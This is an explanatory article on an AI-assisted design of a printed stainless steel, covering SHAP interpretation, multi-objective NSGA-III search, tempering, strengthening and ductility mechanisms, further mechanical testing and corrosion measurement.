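A random forest may contain hundreds of decision trees, and a metallurgist would learn little from reading them all. SHAP values are much easier to read. They can reveal, for instance, that a model's predictions depend mainly on an accident of the dataset, such as which laboratory tested the steel. This is useful, but SHAP values describe the model rather than the metal. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026), which applies SHAP to models of cement, makes the same distinction and does not treat the values as causal effects.

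Suppose most of the copper-bearing steels in a dataset were also tempered, because metallurgists add copper to form precipitates during tempering. A model could then predict strength well from copper content alone. SHAP would correctly show that copper raises the predictions, even if much of the real effect came from tempering. To find out what copper itself does, someone would have to print the same recipe with and without it and heat-treat both versions the same way.

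The models predicted only strength and elongation, not the steel's internal structure. The team found the precipitates and pockets of austenite by examining the finished metal. Manufactur3D and the investor article overstate what the algorithm did when they say it identified a blend that would form an optimal or ideal internal structure.

Related features cause a further difficulty. Suppose that two measures of atomic size, atomic radius and covalent radius, rise and fall exactly together in a dataset. Four teams train simple models that add a certain number of MPa for each unit by which a steel exceeds the average. For a steel one unit above average in both measures, the SHAP values might be:

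| Model | Atomic radius (MPa) | Covalent radius (MPa) | Total (MPa) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 150 | −100 | 50 |

All four models make the same prediction for every steel in the dataset, so no test on those steels could distinguish them. Yet atomic radius is all-important in one set of SHAP values and irrelevant in another, and the last set suggests that a larger covalent radius weakens the steel. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, in practice, SHAP sometimes splits the credit between two highly correlated features and sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one.

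These figures come from a common shortcut that fills in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. The software may then combine one steel's atomic radius with another's covalent radius, a pairing that no real alloy has. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) traced misleading SHAP values in particle physics to this cause. SHAP was varying one measurement of a spray of particles without keeping a closely related measurement consistent with it.

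Lundberg and Lee's own definition avoids impossible combinations by averaging only over cases consistent with the known inputs. In the example, knowing one radius then means knowing the other, so each gets 25 MPa in all four models. But model 1 does not use covalent radius, so it seems odd to give that feature half the credit. Which version is better depends on whether one wants to know what the model uses or what information the features carry.

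Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, showed how often this affects real rankings. Training usually involves some randomness, so retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed can change the order of importance. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models cut the rate of reversals to below 1%, but it requires reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate.

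The problem is hard to avoid with physicochemical features. For steels made from the eight elements in the new recipe, the percentages of the seven elements other than iron determine all 81 features. Correlation filtering removes near-duplicates, but it can't make the remaining features independent. Adding up the credit for related features helps, as the cement study does by reporting SHAP values for whole groups. The risk was limited for Luo and colleagues because they used SHAP to make a shortlist of elements, which can stay the same even if some credit shifts between two measures of atomic size. An exact ranking of the features would be less reliable.

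### Comparing recipes when the goals conflict

Once the elements are shortlisted, the amount of each still has to be chosen. With ten possible levels for each of seven elements, five tempering temperatures and five tempering times, there are 250 million combinations. With twenty levels per element, there would be 32 billion.

There is also no single best combination, because the changes that make a steel stronger often make it less ductile or more expensive. Here are four invented recipes:

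| Recipe | Tensile strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) | Cost of elements (dollars per kg) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,750 | 10 | 6.00 |
| B | 1,650 | 15 | 2.50 |
| C | 1,500 | 18 | 1.50 |
| D | 1,600 | 14 | 3.00 |

Recipe B is stronger, more ductile and cheaper than D, so there is no reason to choose D. B is said to dominate D, which means it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A, which is the strongest, or C, which is the most ductile and the cheapest. Nothing dominates B either, since A costs more and C is weaker. These three make up the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no goal can be improved without worsening another.

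If D cost only $2.00 per kg, B would no longer dominate it, and all four recipes would be on the front. As the number of goals grows, most options are best at some combination of them, so dominance alone eliminates very few. NSGA-III was designed for this situation.

### How NSGA-III searches

The name stands for "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm", and the III marks the third version. The algorithm borrows loosely from evolution. Applied to steel, it goes through these steps:

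1. The software creates a population of perhaps 100 candidates at random. Each is a list of numbers giving the element contents and the tempering temperature and time.
2. It computes the features of each candidate, feeds them to the property models and works out the scores on all the goals.
3. It makes about 100 new candidates from pairs of existing ones. In crossover, the new candidates mix the numbers of their two parents. Parents with 0.4% and 1.0% copper might produce offspring with 0.5% and 0.9%. In mutation, the software makes a small random change, such as moving a tempering temperature from 450 to 480 °C.
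4. It puts the old and new candidates together and sorts them by dominance. Those that nothing dominates form the first rank. The software sets them aside and finds the candidates that nothing else dominates, which form the second rank, and so on.
5. It fills the next population with the first rank, then the second, until it reaches a rank that is too large for the places left.
6. It uses reference points to decide who gets those last places.
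7. It repeats the process from crossover onwards, often for hundreds of generations.

The reference points keep the solutions spread out. Without them, the population might end up as slight variations on one very strong, expensive steel. The software rescales the scores so that strength in megapascals and cost in dollars are comparable, with 0 as the best value of each goal and 1 as roughly the worst on the current front. It then places reference points at even intervals across the possible trade-offs. With three goals and each edge of the range divided into 12 parts, there are 91 points. The software draws a line through each point from the ideal, where every score would be 0, and assigns each candidate to the nearest line. It fills the last places with candidates from lines that have few or no selected candidates so far.

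A population of 100 over 500 generations requires about 50,000 sets of predictions, or about 0.02% of the 250 million combinations on even the coarse grid. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the true front, but rerunning it from a different random start shows whether the answer is stable.

A search like this also tends to select recipes whose properties the models overestimate. If 1,000 candidate steels were equally strong and a model's predictions for them had independent errors of typically 50 MPa, the highest prediction would be about 160 MPa too high. In practice, similar recipes have similar errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it can be large for recipes unlike any in the dataset. Mahata and Beaver kept their new compositions within the range of the training data for this reason. Luo and colleagues' measurements on printed metal are a better guide to the new steel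 than any prediction made during the search.

### Which goals were predicted and which were rules

Manufactur3D's workflow diagram lists four kinds of search target: mechanical properties, cost, procedure and corrosion resistance. The property models could predict only the mechanical properties.

A team can calculate cost from the recipe and the prices of the elements, without machine learning. "Procedure" means the complexity of the processing, which a team can limit by giving every candidate one tempering temperature and one tempering time, which excludes a second heat treatment. Corrosion resistance is harder to handle because the workflow has no corrosion model. The simplest substitute would be a rule about composition, such as a minimum chromium content. Whatever form the target took, the corrosion rate that the team later measured does not confirm a prediction by the property models.

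Other studies also score some goals and impose others as limits. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Genetic Algorithm-Based Optimization of Ultimate Tensile Strength* (2025) maximises strength while aiming for a particular temperature at which the alloy finishes melting.

Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)*, scored alloys on five goals, including yield strength and resistance to penetration by a projectile, and required each alloy to have only one crystal phase. Expert limits on the amount of each element cut about 3.4 million compositions to 1.5 million, and CALPHAD calculations of the phases cut these to about 27,000. The team searched these with a method other than NSGA-III and made 48 of them.

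In their results, vanadium strengthened the alloys but also promoted sigma phase, a brittle compound that broke the single-phase rule. The three strongest alloys contained 24 atomic per cent vanadium, the most the experts had allowed, and so did three of the alloys that failed. When a property keeps improving towards a limit, the best permitted option is at the limit. Filtering out everything near the risky boundary would have removed the best alloys, so the researchers lowered the scores of risky candidates without banning them.

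The same could be true of chromium in the new steel. If the search set a minimum chromium content, and recipes with less chromium scored better on strength or cost, the best candidates would all have contained the minimum amount. The 15% in the final recipe would then have come from the researchers' knowledge of stainless steel, not from the models.

### Choosing one recipe from the front

The search produces a Pareto front of recipes but provides no basis for choosing among them, so someone has to decide how much strength to give up for ductility or a lower price. Press accounts present the final recipe as the algorithm's choice and don't explain how the team made that decision.

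One common method is to pick the recipe closest to an ideal that combines the best score on every goal. Among the invented recipes on the front, the ideal would have a strength of 1,750 MPa, an elongation of 18% and a cost of 1.50 dollars. Recipe B falls short by 100 MPa out of a range of 250, by 3 percentage points out of 8, and by 1.00 dollar out of 4.50. Its distance from the ideal is

√(0.40² + 0.375² + 0.22²) = 0.59.

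The distance is 1.41 for A and 1.00 for C, so B ranks first. But this ranking treats the three goals as equally important. A designer who needed at least 1,700 MPa would have to choose A regardless of the distances.

In *Machine learning—enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real-world constraints*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated more than a million virtual magnesium alloys, compared them on performance, cost and carbon emissions, and presented two rather than a single best one. One contains rare-earth elements and has a yield strength 72.8% higher than alloys of the same family, at similar cost and emissions. The other has no rare earths and matches the mechanical performance of its counterpart made from newly mined metal, but costs 40.4% less and has 88.9% lower emissions.

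### The saving in costly elements

Cost is the easiest goal to check because doing so requires only the recipe. The comparison below is with a typical composition of grade 300, a widely printed maraging steel.

| Element | Grade 300 maraging steel (kg per tonne) | New steel (kg per tonne) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nickel | 180 | 32 |
| Cobalt | 90 | 0 |
| Molybdenum | 50 | 0 |
| Titanium | 7 | 0 |
| Chromium | 0 | 150 |
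| Manganese | under 1 | 8 |
| Copper | 0 | 6 |
| Silicon | under 1 | 5.6 |
| Aluminium | 1 | 4 |

A tonne of the maraging steel contains 320 kg of nickel, cobalt and molybdenum, the elements that make such steels expensive. A tonne of the new steel contains 32 kg of nickel and no cobalt or molybdenum. It needs 150 kg of chromium instead, but chromium bought as ferrochrome, an alloy with iron, costs much less per kilogram than nickel, which is itself usually cheaper than cobalt or molybdenum.

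The price of a printed part would fall by much less than a factor of ten, because turning metal into fine powder and running the laser are both expensive. A powder that few customers order may also cost more to produce than a standard one. Li, Wang and colleagues included processing and the source of the metal in their cost estimates, as well as the elements.

The two steels aren't direct substitutes either. Grade 300 typically reaches around 2,000 MPa after heat treatment, so it is stronger than the new steel, but it is less ductile and not stainless. The new steel's single heat treatment isn't unusual among printed steels, since workshops often treat printed maraging steel in one step too, for several hours at about 490 °C.

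## How the steel is printed and heat-treated, and why it is strong and ductile

### Printing and tempering the samples

Luo and colleagues printed their samples by LDED, and the reports that name LPBF instead are almost certainly mistaken. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* states that tests on LPBF printers matched the model's predictions exactly, but its summary of the experiment names LDED as the method.

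Anyone who repeats the work with LPBF instead of LDED could get a different amount of austenite, and a different strength, from the same powder, because the metal cools at a different rate. Metal in LDED typically cools at hundreds to tens of thousands of degrees per second, while in LPBF the rate can reach a million or more. Slower cooling produces coarser crystals and gives the elements more time to separate as the metal freezes.

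For tests like these, laboratories usually print a small block on a steel plate and machine test bars out of it, avoiding the lowest layers, which contain some melted metal from the plate. As each track of the new steel freezes, the first crystals take up less nickel and copper than the liquid around them, so the last liquid to freeze is richer in both. As the steel cools further, most of it passes through austenite and becomes martensite at around 200 °C, though some austenite remains. That temperature comes from a formula that may not be accurate for this recipe.

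Steels with this much chromium can also keep some δ-ferrite, a soft crystal form of iron that appears as the melt freezes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Microstructure and mechanical properties of high-efficiency laser-directed energy deposited...*, found it in 15-5PH, a commercial stainless steel with about 15% chromium, 5% nickel and 3% copper. Forged 15-5PH is typically all martensite. When they printed the alloy with a high-power laser, the chromium became unevenly distributed and the metal cooled too fast for all the ferrite to turn into austenite. The remaining ferrite made the steel noticeably weaker.

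The new steel has as much chromium as 15-5PH and less nickel, which alone would make it more likely to contain ferrite. Its extra carbon helps offset the lower nickel, because carbon also favours austenite, and much more strongly. A common rule from welding counts 1% carbon as equivalent to 30% nickel. By that rule, the new steel's 0.16% carbon is equivalent to 4.8% nickel, while the 0.07% maximum in 15-5PH is equivalent to 2.1%.

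Luo and colleagues heated the printed steel at 480 °C for six hours. Kang and colleagues had turned their printed 410 steel back into austenite before tempering it, but Luo and colleagues skipped that step because printing had already produced martensite. Skipping it preserves the fine crystals and many of the dislocations that form during rapid cooling.

This shortcut doesn't suit every printed steel. *Post-Heat Treatment Design of High-Strength Low-Alloy Steels* (2019) describes a copper-bearing steel printed by LPBF and then heated under high gas pressure to close its pores. Its hardness peaked after five hours of tempering at 550 °C. It reached its highest yield strength, 812 MPa, only when the researchers turned it into austenite and back several times before tempering. Without that treatment, the tempered steel was considerably weaker but stretched further.

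### The tensile results

The investor article is the only press account that includes the scatter of the results. The figures in the first column below are estimates, back-calculated from the reported improvements.

| Property | As-printed (estimated) | After tempering (measured) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tensile strength (MPa) | about 1,320 | 1,713 ± 17 |
| Yield strength (MPa) | not reported | 1,502 ± 33 |
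| Elongation (%) | about 8 | 15.5 ± 0.7 |

The headline figures, 30% stronger and twice as ductile, compare the tempered steel with the same steel as printed, not with other steels. The tempered steel's strength of 1,713 MPa and elongation of 15.5% imply as-printed values of about 1,320 MPa and just under 8%. If "about 30%" means 25% to 35%, the as-printed strength was between 1,270 and 1,370 MPa. The energy needed to break a bar is roughly proportional to its strength multiplied by its elongation, so tempering increased that energy by a factor of about 2.6.

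The 1,713 MPa tensile strength is a measurement, though the investor article attributes it to the AI model. The ± figure suggests this, because that kind of scatter comes from pulling several bars. Press accounts don't give the number of bars or explain what the ± represents. Researchers often test three and report the standard deviation. If Luo and colleagues did so, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about ±42 MPa for tensile strength and ±82 MPa for yield strength. Even the bottom of the yield strength range, 1,420 MPa, is above the traditional 1,380 MPa threshold for ultrahigh-strength steel.

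The results varied little between bars in this experiment, but they could vary more with another batch of powder or another machine.

Elongation also depends on the length over which the laboratory measures it. Suppose a bar stretches evenly by 8% and the neck then adds 2 millimetres. The total elongation is 16% over a measured length of 25 millimetres but only 12% over 50 millimetres. Printed samples tend to be small, and small bars usually have short measured lengths, so a difference of two or three percentage points between studies may mean very little.

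### Cutting and looping

A dislocation can get past the steel's copper and nickel-aluminium particles by cutting through them or by looping around them.

A dislocation cuts through a particle when the particle is small and its crystal lines up with the surrounding iron. In nickel-aluminium, the two kinds of atom alternate in a regular pattern. A dislocation passing through shifts one half of the particle against the other, which puts some atoms next to the wrong neighbours. This takes energy, so the dislocation needs extra stress. Copper particles resist cutting differently. *Post-Heat Treatment Design* explains that copper first separates out as tiny spheres with the same crystal pattern as the iron, because copper and iron atoms are similar in size. These spheres are softer than iron, but a dislocation has less energy inside one, so it needs extra stress to leave.

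Larger particles are harder to cut. Once they are large enough, it takes less stress for the dislocation to bow out between them than to cut through them. The dislocation bends around each particle until its arms meet on the far side and join, then moves on, leaving a ring around the particle. The physicist Egon Orowan described this process in the 1940s.

A simple balance of forces gives the stress it requires. A dislocation resists bending rather like a stretched string, with a tension of about Gb²/2, where G is the metal's stiffness in shear and b is the distance by which one passing dislocation shifts the crystal. A shear stress τ pushes a segment of length L with a force τbL. The tension at the two ends can hold it back with a force of at most Gb², so the line breaks through when

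τ = Gb/L.

Halving the gap between particles doubles the stress. This version overestimates the effect of very small particles, mainly because the two arms of the bowed line attract each other across the particle. A widely used correction, which also converts the shear stress into the pulling stress of a tensile test, is

Δσ = 0.538 × (Gb√f / d) × ln(d/2b),

where Δσ is the increase in yield strength, d the particle diameter and f the fraction of the steel's volume that the particles occupy. For steel, G is about 80,000 MPa and b about 0.25 nanometres.

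### How much the particles could contribute

The steel's copper content limits f, the fraction of its volume taken up by copper particles, to about 0.5%. A hundred grams of the steel takes up about 12.9 cubic centimetres and contains 0.6 grams of copper. Copper has a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, so if all of it went into particles, they would occupy 0.067 cubic centimetres.

For nickel-aluminium the limit comes from the aluminium, because the compound needs equal numbers of the two atoms and the steel has far more nickel. The 0.4 grams of aluminium can combine with 0.87 grams of nickel. At a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre, the resulting 1.27 grams would fill about 1.7% of the volume. Together the two kinds of particle could therefore make up at most 2.2% of the steel. With f = 0.022, the formula gives:

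| Particle diameter (nanometres) | Typical distance between centres (nanometres) | Increase in yield strength from looping (MPa) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 24 | 730 |
| 10 | 49 | 480 |
| 20 | 98 | 290 |
| 50 | 244 | 150 |

These figures are upper limits, because some copper and aluminium will stay dissolved and the smallest particles add less strength than predicted by the formula. Dislocations can cut through those particles more easily than they can loop around them. If only half of the available atoms formed particles, the increase for particles 10 nanometres in diameter would fall from 480 to about 340 MPa.

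Tempering raised the tensile strength by about 390 MPa. Particles about 13 nanometres across would be enough to explain that, if all the available atoms had formed particles and nothing else in the steel had changed. But martensite softens as its trapped carbon moves out, so the particles probably had to make up for that loss too. The comparison is also loose because the formula gives yield strength, and the published press figures do not include the as-printed yield strength. Still, it shows that the small amounts of copper and aluminium in the steel could have strengthened it this much if the particles stayed small.

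The press accounts identify the particles seen under the microscope but don't give their sizes or share of the volume. Zhang and colleagues measured copper-rich particles in a similar steel, heat-treated 15-5PH, and found that they averaged 11.7 nanometres in the martensite and 28.6 in the ferrite. But 15-5PH contains around five times as much copper as the new steel, whose strengthening probably depends more on nickel-aluminium.

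The low temperature helps to keep the particles small. Standard diffusion data suggest that a copper atom in a perfect iron crystal diffuses only about ten nanometres in six hours at 480 °C. Nickel and aluminium also diffuse slowly. Particles can therefore grow only by taking in nearby atoms, so many small ones form instead of a few large ones. Atoms diffuse faster along dislocations, so the real distances in martensite are somewhat longer.

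The new steel could also contain carbides, though press accounts don't mention any. If all of its carbon combined with chromium in the most common carbide of stainless steels, the carbides would fill about 3% of the volume, more than the other two kinds of particle together. Some of the carbon must be in the martensite and austenite, so the actual share would be lower.

Nickel-aluminium particles can also make steel less able to withstand a sudden blow. *Effects of Ni and Al on microstructural evolution* examines steels in which dislocations cut through the particles, broke them up and started tiny cracks. Adjusting the particles gave a workable compromise between strength and impact resistance, with a yield strength of 1,868 MPa and 26 joules absorbed in an impact test.

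### How austenite delays fracture

The particles explain the increase in strength, but alone they would probably reduce ductility. The investor article attributes the ductility to tiny pockets of a softer phase, which it compares to shock absorbers. This comparison leaves out that the austenite turns into martensite under strain, which hardens the steel where it would otherwise start to neck.

The new martensite takes up a few per cent more room than the austenite it replaces, so it pushes against the surrounding metal and creates new dislocations. These add to the hardening from the martensite. A bar pulled to 8% strain at an engineering stress of 1,713 MPa has a true stress of about 1,850 MPa. By Considère's condition, it will start to neck unless it hardens by at least 18.5 MPa for each further 1% of strain. Austenite that keeps transforming as the bar stretches can provide some of that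 hardening.

Researchers at A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, observed this in 4340, a low-alloy steel, which they printed by LPBF. Lower laser power and scanning speed left much more austenite in the metal, according to the agency's *Hidden strength in printed steel*. When the researchers stretched the steel, the austenite gradually turned into martensite and the steel kept hardening, which delayed necking.

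The austenite has to be stable enough to survive the early part of the stretch but not so stable that it never transforms. Metallurgists often describe its stability by a temperature called M<sub>d30</sub>, at which a strain of 30% turns half of the austenite into martensite. If M<sub>d30</sub> is well above room temperature, the austenite transforms early. If it is far below, the austenite hardly transforms at all. A formula from the 1950s estimates it in °C from the weight percentages of the elements:

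M<sub>d30</sub> = 413 − 462(C + N) − 9.2Si − 8.1Mn − 13.7Cr − 9.5Ni − 18.5Mo.

The formula gives about 92 °C for austenite with the overall composition of the new steel and no nitrogen, so this austenite would transform readily at room temperature. It gives 27 °C for austenite with 0.3% carbon and −19 °C for austenite with 0.4% carbon. The formula was fitted to ordinary stainless steels that are entirely austenite, so these numbers are rough for small pockets of austenite inside martensite, but they do show how strongly carbon affects the result.

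Tempering can supply that carbon. Carbon atoms are small enough to slip between the iron atoms, and at 480 °C they can travel a fraction of a millimetre in six hours, while copper atoms travel only nanometres. Carbon tends to move out of martensite, which can hold very little of it in equilibrium, and into any nearby austenite.

*Nanoscale austenite reversion through partitioning, segregation, and kinetic freezing* (2012) documents the process in a steel of iron, chromium and carbon with a strength of about 2,000 MPa. After quenching and before tempering, its austenite had no more carbon than the rest of the metal. The austenite transformed almost as soon as the load was high enough, and the steel broke with almost no permanent stretch. Tempering at 400 °C added differing amounts of carbon to the austenite, so some parts transformed early in the stretch and others late, and ductility improved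 drastically. The amount of austenite hardly changed in the first minute of tempering but grew after that, as some of the martensite turned back into austenite.

Austenite can also be made too stable. *On the relation between microstructure and impact toughness* (2025) examined printed 17-4PH, a stainless steel hardened by copper. In one version, heated at 620 °C for four hours, the austenite became so stable that little of it transformed under strain, and the steel lost the benefit of that transformation. According to the paper, copper strongly stabilises austenite, but the M<sub>d30</sub> formula leaves it out. The surrounding martensite, which hardly deformed, may also have held the austenite too tightly for it to expand. Grain size seems to have mattered less, since this version had coarser austenite grains and still transformed the least.

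Where the austenite forms may also matter. As printed metal freezes, nickel and other elements collect between the first crystals and form a fine network through the metal. *Thermally tailored cellular microstructure enhances ductility in additively manufactured maraging steel* (2026) reports that heating a printed maraging steel to a temperature at which both austenite and ferrite are stable turned such a network into austenite and made the steel more ductile.

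Together these effects plausibly explain how one treatment made the new steel both stronger and more ductile. At 480 °C, copper, nickel and aluminium form small particles that strengthen the steel more than the softening of the martensite weakens it. The martensite becomes less brittle as it loses trapped carbon, and the austenite that gains this carbon transforms more gradually as the steel is stretched. Confirming this gradual transformation in the new steel would require measuring the amount of austenite before and after stretching, for instance by X-ray diffraction, in both as-printed and tempered samples. It is harder to establish how much each change contributed to the doubled elongation, because they all happen in the same six hours.

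### How it compares with other steels

The most obvious comparison is with 15-5PH, a commercial steel that has a similar amount of chromium and also gets its strength from particles. The materials database Matmatch lists tensile strengths from 910 to 1,510 MPa and elongations from 6.9% to 16% for hardened 15-5PH. The values vary with heat treatment, and the strongest versions usually stretch least. After heat treatment, the new steel is about 200 MPa stronger than the strongest 15-5PH listed, and its elongation is near the top of the range. As printed, its strength of roughly 1,320 MPa and elongation of 8% are within the ranges for 15-5PH.

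Another steel printed by LDED is also weaker and less ductile than the AI-designed steel. In *Programmable mechanical properties of additively manufactured novel steel*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a tensile strength of about 1,540 MPa and an elongation of 8.1% for a steel of iron, nickel, titanium and aluminium. Their steel needed no heat treatment, which makes their process even shorter.

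Beyond LDED the picture changes:

| Steel or alloy | How it was made | Tensile strength (MPa) | Yield strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New steel | LDED, tempered | 1,713 | 1,502 | 15.5 |
| 15-5PH, hardened | Commercial grade | 910–1,510 | 590–1,350 | 6.9–16 |
| Iron-nickel-titanium-aluminium steel | LDED, as-printed | about 1,540 | – | 8.1 |
| Grade 4340 | LPBF | 1,747 | – | – |
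| POSTECH iron-cobalt-nickel-molybdenum alloy | Laser-printed, lower-temperature treatment | – | 1,840 | low |
| Maraging stainless steel | Aged, not described as printed | about 1,910 | about 1,750 | about 10.5 |

The printed 4340 from A*STAR is slightly stronger than the new steel and is a cheap grade with little nickel, but it rusts. Li, Jiang and colleagues developed the maraging stainless steel in the last row (*Evolution and strengthening of nanoprecipitates in a high strength maraging stainless steel*, 2024). It combines several kinds of particle with austenite that forms during heat treatment. It is almost 200 MPa stronger than the new steel but about a third less ductile.

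POSTECH, a science and technology university in Pohang, South Korea, announced its alloy in June 2026. The work appeared in the same journal as the new steel. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *포스텍, 세계 최고 수준 강도·연성 조합 갖춘 3D 프린팅용 초고강도 철계 합금* that Hyoung Seop Kim's group used the honeycomb of cells, each a few hundred nanometres across, that forms when laser-melted powder freezes. Molybdenum collected at the cell walls. Heat treatment at a fairly low temperature raised the yield strength to 1,840 MPa, but it produced hard, brittle films along the walls, and the metal did not stretch well. A hotter treatment removed most of the films.

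Kim's group therefore had to choose the temperature that gave the best balance, as Luo and colleagues did. At its strongest, the Korean alloy has a yield strength 338 MPa higher than the new steel's, but it depends on cobalt and molybdenum, two of the elements that Luo and colleagues set out to avoid.

In tensile tests, the new steel's elongation is unusually high for a steel with a strength of about 1,700 MPa, though other steels are stronger. It reaches this combination with inexpensive ingredients and one short heat treatment. Exact rankings are unreliable because bar sizes and test methods differ.

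### Tests that a structural part would still need

The press figures for the new steel's mechanical behaviour all come from tensile tests. *Most 3D Printing Metals Are Adapted* notes that the team has tested only printed samples and that real parts will require more work. An aircraft or marine engineer would want several other kinds of measurement before using the steel.

Fracture toughness is a metal's resistance to the growth of an existing crack. A tensile test doesn't measure it, because the bar is smooth. For a shallow crack of depth a at the surface of a part under stress σ, the crack grows suddenly when

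1.12σ√(πa) = K,

where K is the fracture toughness. Suppose a part carries 1,000 MPa, two-thirds of the new steel's yield strength. With a toughness of 50 MPa√m, which would be moderate for such a strong steel, a crack 0.6 millimetres deep would be enough to break it. With 100 MPa√m the critical depth would be 2.5 millimetres, which inspectors could find much more easily.

Laboratories usually measure impact toughness, a related property, by swinging a pendulum into a notched bar and recording the energy the bar absorbs. The test is particularly important for this steel because of its tempering temperature. Handbooks commonly advise against tempering martensitic stainless steels between about 425 and 600 °C, since it can make them vulnerable to sudden blows even when they still do well in a tensile test. Near 475 °C, chromium and iron can also begin to separate within the crystal, which makes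 the metal harder and more brittle. Six hours may be too short for much separation at 15% chromium, but only a test can show whether it is. For parts that must survive impacts, engineers also need to know how the metal behaves at very high rates of deformation. *Dynamic Mechanical Response and Deformation Mechanism*, by Wang, Ran and colleagues, examines this behavior in laser-printed AerMet100.

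Fatigue is failure under repeated loading. As a rule of thumb, polished steel bars can indefinitely survive a stress of about half their tensile strength, but only up to a tensile strength of about 1,400 MPa. For stronger steels, the limit stays near 700 MPa because cracks start at small flaws. One therefore can't assume that the new steel would withstand 850 MPa, about half its tensile strength, indefinitely. Printed metal also has more places for cracks to start, such as pores, unmelted powder and rough surfaces.

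Printed metal can also behave differently in different directions. Crystals tend to grow upwards from one layer into the next, and flaws tend to lie flat between layers. A flat flaw may barely weaken a bar pulled along the layers, but it can open up when the bar is pulled at right angles to them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Microstructure and Mechanical Properties of Laser-Directed Energy Deposition of 15-5PH Stainless Steel*, compared different directions for this reason. Press accounts of the new steel give one set of results and don't specify the direction of pull.

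Hydrogen embrittlement is another concern for any steel this strong, especially in sea air. *Influence of isothermal tempering on microstructures and hydrogen-environmentally embrittlement susceptibility* treats tempering time at 482 °C as one way to improve printed AerMet100's resistance to hydrogen. The six hours of tempering that give the new steel its best tensile results may not give it the best resistance to hydrogen.

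Full-size parts may not have the same properties as small samples. A thick part cools more slowly than a small block, which can change the amounts of martensite and austenite, and its lower layers spend longer at temperatures where particles form and grow. To check for differences, researchers would need to cut bars from several places in a large part and compare them. Kim's group faces the same task with another printed alloy, which needed no heat treatment and had a yield strength above 1,000 MPa at every temperature tested between −196 and 600 °C. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in November, in *영하 196도에서 영상 600도까지 견디는 금속 나온다*, that Kim plans to check whether large parts come out consistently and how the metal withstands repeated loads and long exposure to heat.

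## How well the steel resists corrosion, and why

In salt water, the new steel corroded at an average rate of 0.105 millimetres a year. Manufactur3D reports that it outperformed standard commercial stainless steels, including AISI 420, a common knife steel. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* quotes Luo and colleagues calling its corrosion resistance "exceptional". Press accounts don't give the rate for AISI 420, the strength of the salt solution, the length of the test or the method. Hongmei Zhu's laboratory probably tested the new steel much as it had tested an earlier one. For the earlier steel, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microstructure and Properties of the LDEDed Cu‑Bearing Martensitic Stainless Steel*, used a room-temperature solution of 3.5% sodium chloride, about as salty as the sea.

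### The chromium-rich film

When steel corrodes in water, iron atoms at the surface give up electrons and dissolve. Oxygen in the water takes up the electrons, usually at another spot on the same surface:

Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The dissolved iron then reacts with more oxygen and water to form rust. The reaction that releases electrons and the reaction that consumes them must run at the same rate, because the electrons have nowhere else to go. Slowing either reaction therefore slows the corrosion.

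Chromium forms a dense oxide, Cr₂O₃, that metal ions can hardly cross, so the metal dissolves more slowly. This protection is called passivation. With too little chromium, patches of iron oxide interrupt the film. A steel needs about 11% chromium to be stainless, which is enough for mild conditions. *Influence of Microstructure on the Corrosion Resistance of Low Carbon Uns S41003* describes a cheap stainless grade with only 10.5–11% chromium as a promising alternative to carbon steel. But chloride ions in salt water attack the film, so a steel with well over 11% chromium can still corrode in the sea.

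### Measuring a corrosion rate

The direct method is to weigh a clean sample, leave it in salt water, remove the rust and weigh it again. If the sample has lost a mass m from a surface of area A in a time t, and the metal's density is ρ, the rate is

rate = m / (ρAt).

The new steel has a density of about 7.75 grams per cubic centimetre. At a corrosion rate of 0.105 millimetres a year, a sample with 10 square centimetres of surface would lose 67 milligrams in 30 days.

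Some studies report corrosion only as mass lost. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2025) used deep learning to design a low-cost weathering steel, which relies on a compact layer of rust for protection. After 576 hours in a simulated marine environment, its corrosion rate was 0.54 grams per square metre per hour. At that rate, the steel would lose 4,730 grams per square metre in a year, or a layer about 0.6 millimetres thick.

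The electrical method is much faster. Each atom that dissolves releases a known number of electrons, so a current can be converted into a loss of metal:

rate = iE / (Fρ),

where i is the current per unit of area, F is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and E is the mass of metal that dissolves for each mole of electrons released. If iron and nickel atoms each give up two electrons and chromium atoms three, E is about 25.6 grams for the new steel. A loss of 0.105 millimetres a year then corresponds to 9.7 microamperes per square centimetre. The conversion factor in Zhu and colleagues' results would make it 10.8, so 10 is a fair round figure.

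Researchers have to measure this current indirectly, because at rest the currents from the two reactions cancel out. They use an instrument to shift the sample's voltage away from its resting value, so that one reaction outpaces the other. They then plot the voltage against the logarithm of the current and extend the straight part of the curve back to the resting voltage, where they read off the corrosion current.

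The speed of the voltage scan affects the result. Brownlie, Hodgkiess and colleagues (2022), in *Electrochemical Evaluation of the Effect of Different NaCl Concentrations*, let each sample settle for 15 minutes and then changed the voltage by 10 millivolts a minute. Zhu and colleagues changed it sixty times as fast, by 10 millivolts a second, and went from −1.5 to +1.0 volts in about four minutes. At −1.5 volts, water breaks down into hydrogen at the metal's surface, which can damage the oxide film just before the measurement and leave it little time to recover. If Luo and colleagues used Zhu's settings, their steel might corrode more slowly than 0.105 millimetres a year after a few weeks in the sea.

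### "Rust-proof" and "never rusts"

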